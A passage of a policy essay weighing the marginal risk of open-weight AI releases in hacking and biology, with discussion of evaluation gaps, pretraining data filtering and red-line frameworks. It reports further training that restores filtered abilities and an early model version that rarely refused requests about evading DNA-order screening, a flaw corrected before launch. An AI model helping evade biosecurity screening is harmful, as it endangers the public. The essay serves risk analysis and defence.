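| Risk without open models | Attackers already had fuzzers and Metasploit | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping tools |
| Existing defences | Layers of protection, and rewards for reporting flaws | Websites can remove images, but many people already have the software |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Several real incidents, with clear harm to victims |
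| Defence against the addition | Defenders can search their own software with the same models | Models run on a phone or laptop, so efforts have to focus on distribution |
| Judgement in February 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

The image generators were much less autonomous than today's hacking models, but they added a lot of risk because they let unskilled people make images of a particular person, and because victims had no equivalent of a patch. The problem has continued. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, describes open models as the "tool of choice" for people who generate images of child sexual abuse, because they work offline and few companies can moderate the models' output.

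The judgement about flaw-finding is now out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had used open models successfully for this, but CrowdStrike has since reported that older open models work well enough for many of the groups it tracks. The low estimate also depended on three stated assumptions, which all look weaker than they did:

- *Defenders would keep better access to the best tools.* The best closed models are still ahead, but only by months on AISI's estimate, and in July their safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in.
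- *Defenders would invest in using those tools.* Mozilla and Google have done so on a large scale, while volunteer projects have a backlog of thousands of unpatched flaws.
- *The balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.* In one of Heldt and colleagues' comparisons, a newer OpenAI model had improved far more at attack than at repair.

Kapoor and colleagues also limited this analysis to finding flaws and said that other cyber threats, such as writing malicious software, needed separate analyses. Today's models also build exploits and carry out break-ins, so the 2024 estimate no longer supports releasing a model like GLM-5.3. Nobody has measured the marginal risk now, so we can't conclude that it is high.

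Comparing each release with what already exists has a further weakness, because every new model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable. For instance, if ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5%, the total risk rises by 63%.

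Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible advice for people writing a rule that everyone will follow, but it is less useful to a single developer whose competitors will publish regardless, because holding back may then achieve very little. A developer making its own decision needs to know the marginal risk, meaning the risk its release would add, while a government setting rules for all developers needs to know the total risk.

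Marginal risk is also only part of a release decision. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method can't weigh the risk against the benefits of openness or cover kinds of misuse nobody has thought of.

### Biology

Biology is the field where people most often doubt that openness would favour defence. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now match or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In one study, a model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

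Attackers need more than knowledge, however. Some experts think novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complicated laboratory work. Earlier studies comparing people using a model with people using only the internet found little or no benefit from the model, while a more recent one found a substantial benefit. The samples were small, and researchers usually have to use harmless substitute tasks because laws and treaties restrict the real ones. In 2025 several developers added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that their models would help novices.

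Biological defences take much longer to put in place than a browser update. The defences that Bengio and colleagues list include screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early, stockpiling vaccines and medicines, and reducing the spread of disease indoors. Governments and companies need years to build these, and a failure could kill many people in the meantime. AI also helps defenders, since the abilities that worry biosecurity experts overlap with those used to design vaccines and drugs. The balance of these effects is uncertain, but there is much less reason than in software to assume that defenders would have the advantage.

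The software precedent does apply to some of biology's defences. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous requests. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how researchers used AI tools to show that this software missed some of them. The researchers treated the flaw like a zero-day. They asked Microsoft's security staff how to handle it and, before publishing, told the people who could fix it. The updated software could detect the requests it had missed.

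They also had to decide whom to tell, and reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. This applies Shevlane and Dafoe's first question, whether somebody would get the knowledge anyway. Microsoft calls the comparison with a zero-day imperfect. An update can improve the screening of orders but cannot protect people once a disease is spreading.

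### Many abilities in one release

Supporters of openness can reply that biological risk is no reason to withhold a model that is dangerous only at hacking, or the other way round. On this view, a developer should judge each ability separately and limit the dangerous ones during training. OpenAI did the first of these in 2025 before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, to see what a determined attacker could get out of the weights. Such care is unusual. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the testing standards they propose, and most met none.

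*Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides the strongest evidence for limiting an ability in training. It describes removing text about biological threats before training a model, which added less than 1% to the computing needed. The filtered model then resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in a request, so filtering limits what a model knows without limiting how well it reasons.

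In later work, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues found that filtering weakened specialised biology models in the intended area and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training restored the lost ability at modest cost. This matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

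Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Text about dangerous pathogens is a small and fairly distinct part of that data, and most users would not miss it. Hacking is harder to separate from general programming skill, which is probably why Moonshot's filtering had only a modest effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Judging a model's abilities separately also leaves a practical problem, because publishing the weights releases all of them together. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, besides being good at hacking, refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the same tests. Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, but everyone who downloaded it for that purpose also got its weaker biological safeguards, whereas Metasploit's users got only exploits. Even if the precedent justified releasing a model's hacking skills, it would not settle whether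 to publish the weights.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) bases the release decision on a model's most dangerous ability. Tse's organisation, Concordia AI, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. It adopts separate limits, called red lines, for five areas: hacking, biology, chemistry, mass persuasion and loss of human control. Under the framework, a developer should suspend a release if the model crosses any of these lines.

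The rule is cautious, but it can block many useful models. If a model has an independent chance p of crossing each of n red lines, the chance that it crosses at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If models had an independent 10% chance of having a dangerous ability in each of the five areas, developers would have to hold back 41% of them, most because of a single ability. A security team could then lose access to a model that is good for investigating break-ins because of the model's abilities in chemistry.

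The developer of a closed model can avoid this by giving different users different safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested several versions of one OpenAI model that differed only in their safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It found that in one early version, the model itself rarely refused requests related to evading biological screening, and OpenAI corrected this before launch.

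Researchers are working on an equivalent for open weights. Maiwald and colleagues describe training methods that concentrate a risky ability in a small part of the model, which the developer can then cut out. Trusted users would get the full model, and everyone else would get the version without that ability. This could work well for biology, where few people need the removed ability. It is less promising for hacking, because the reduced version would be of little use to a team in Hugging Face's position in July.
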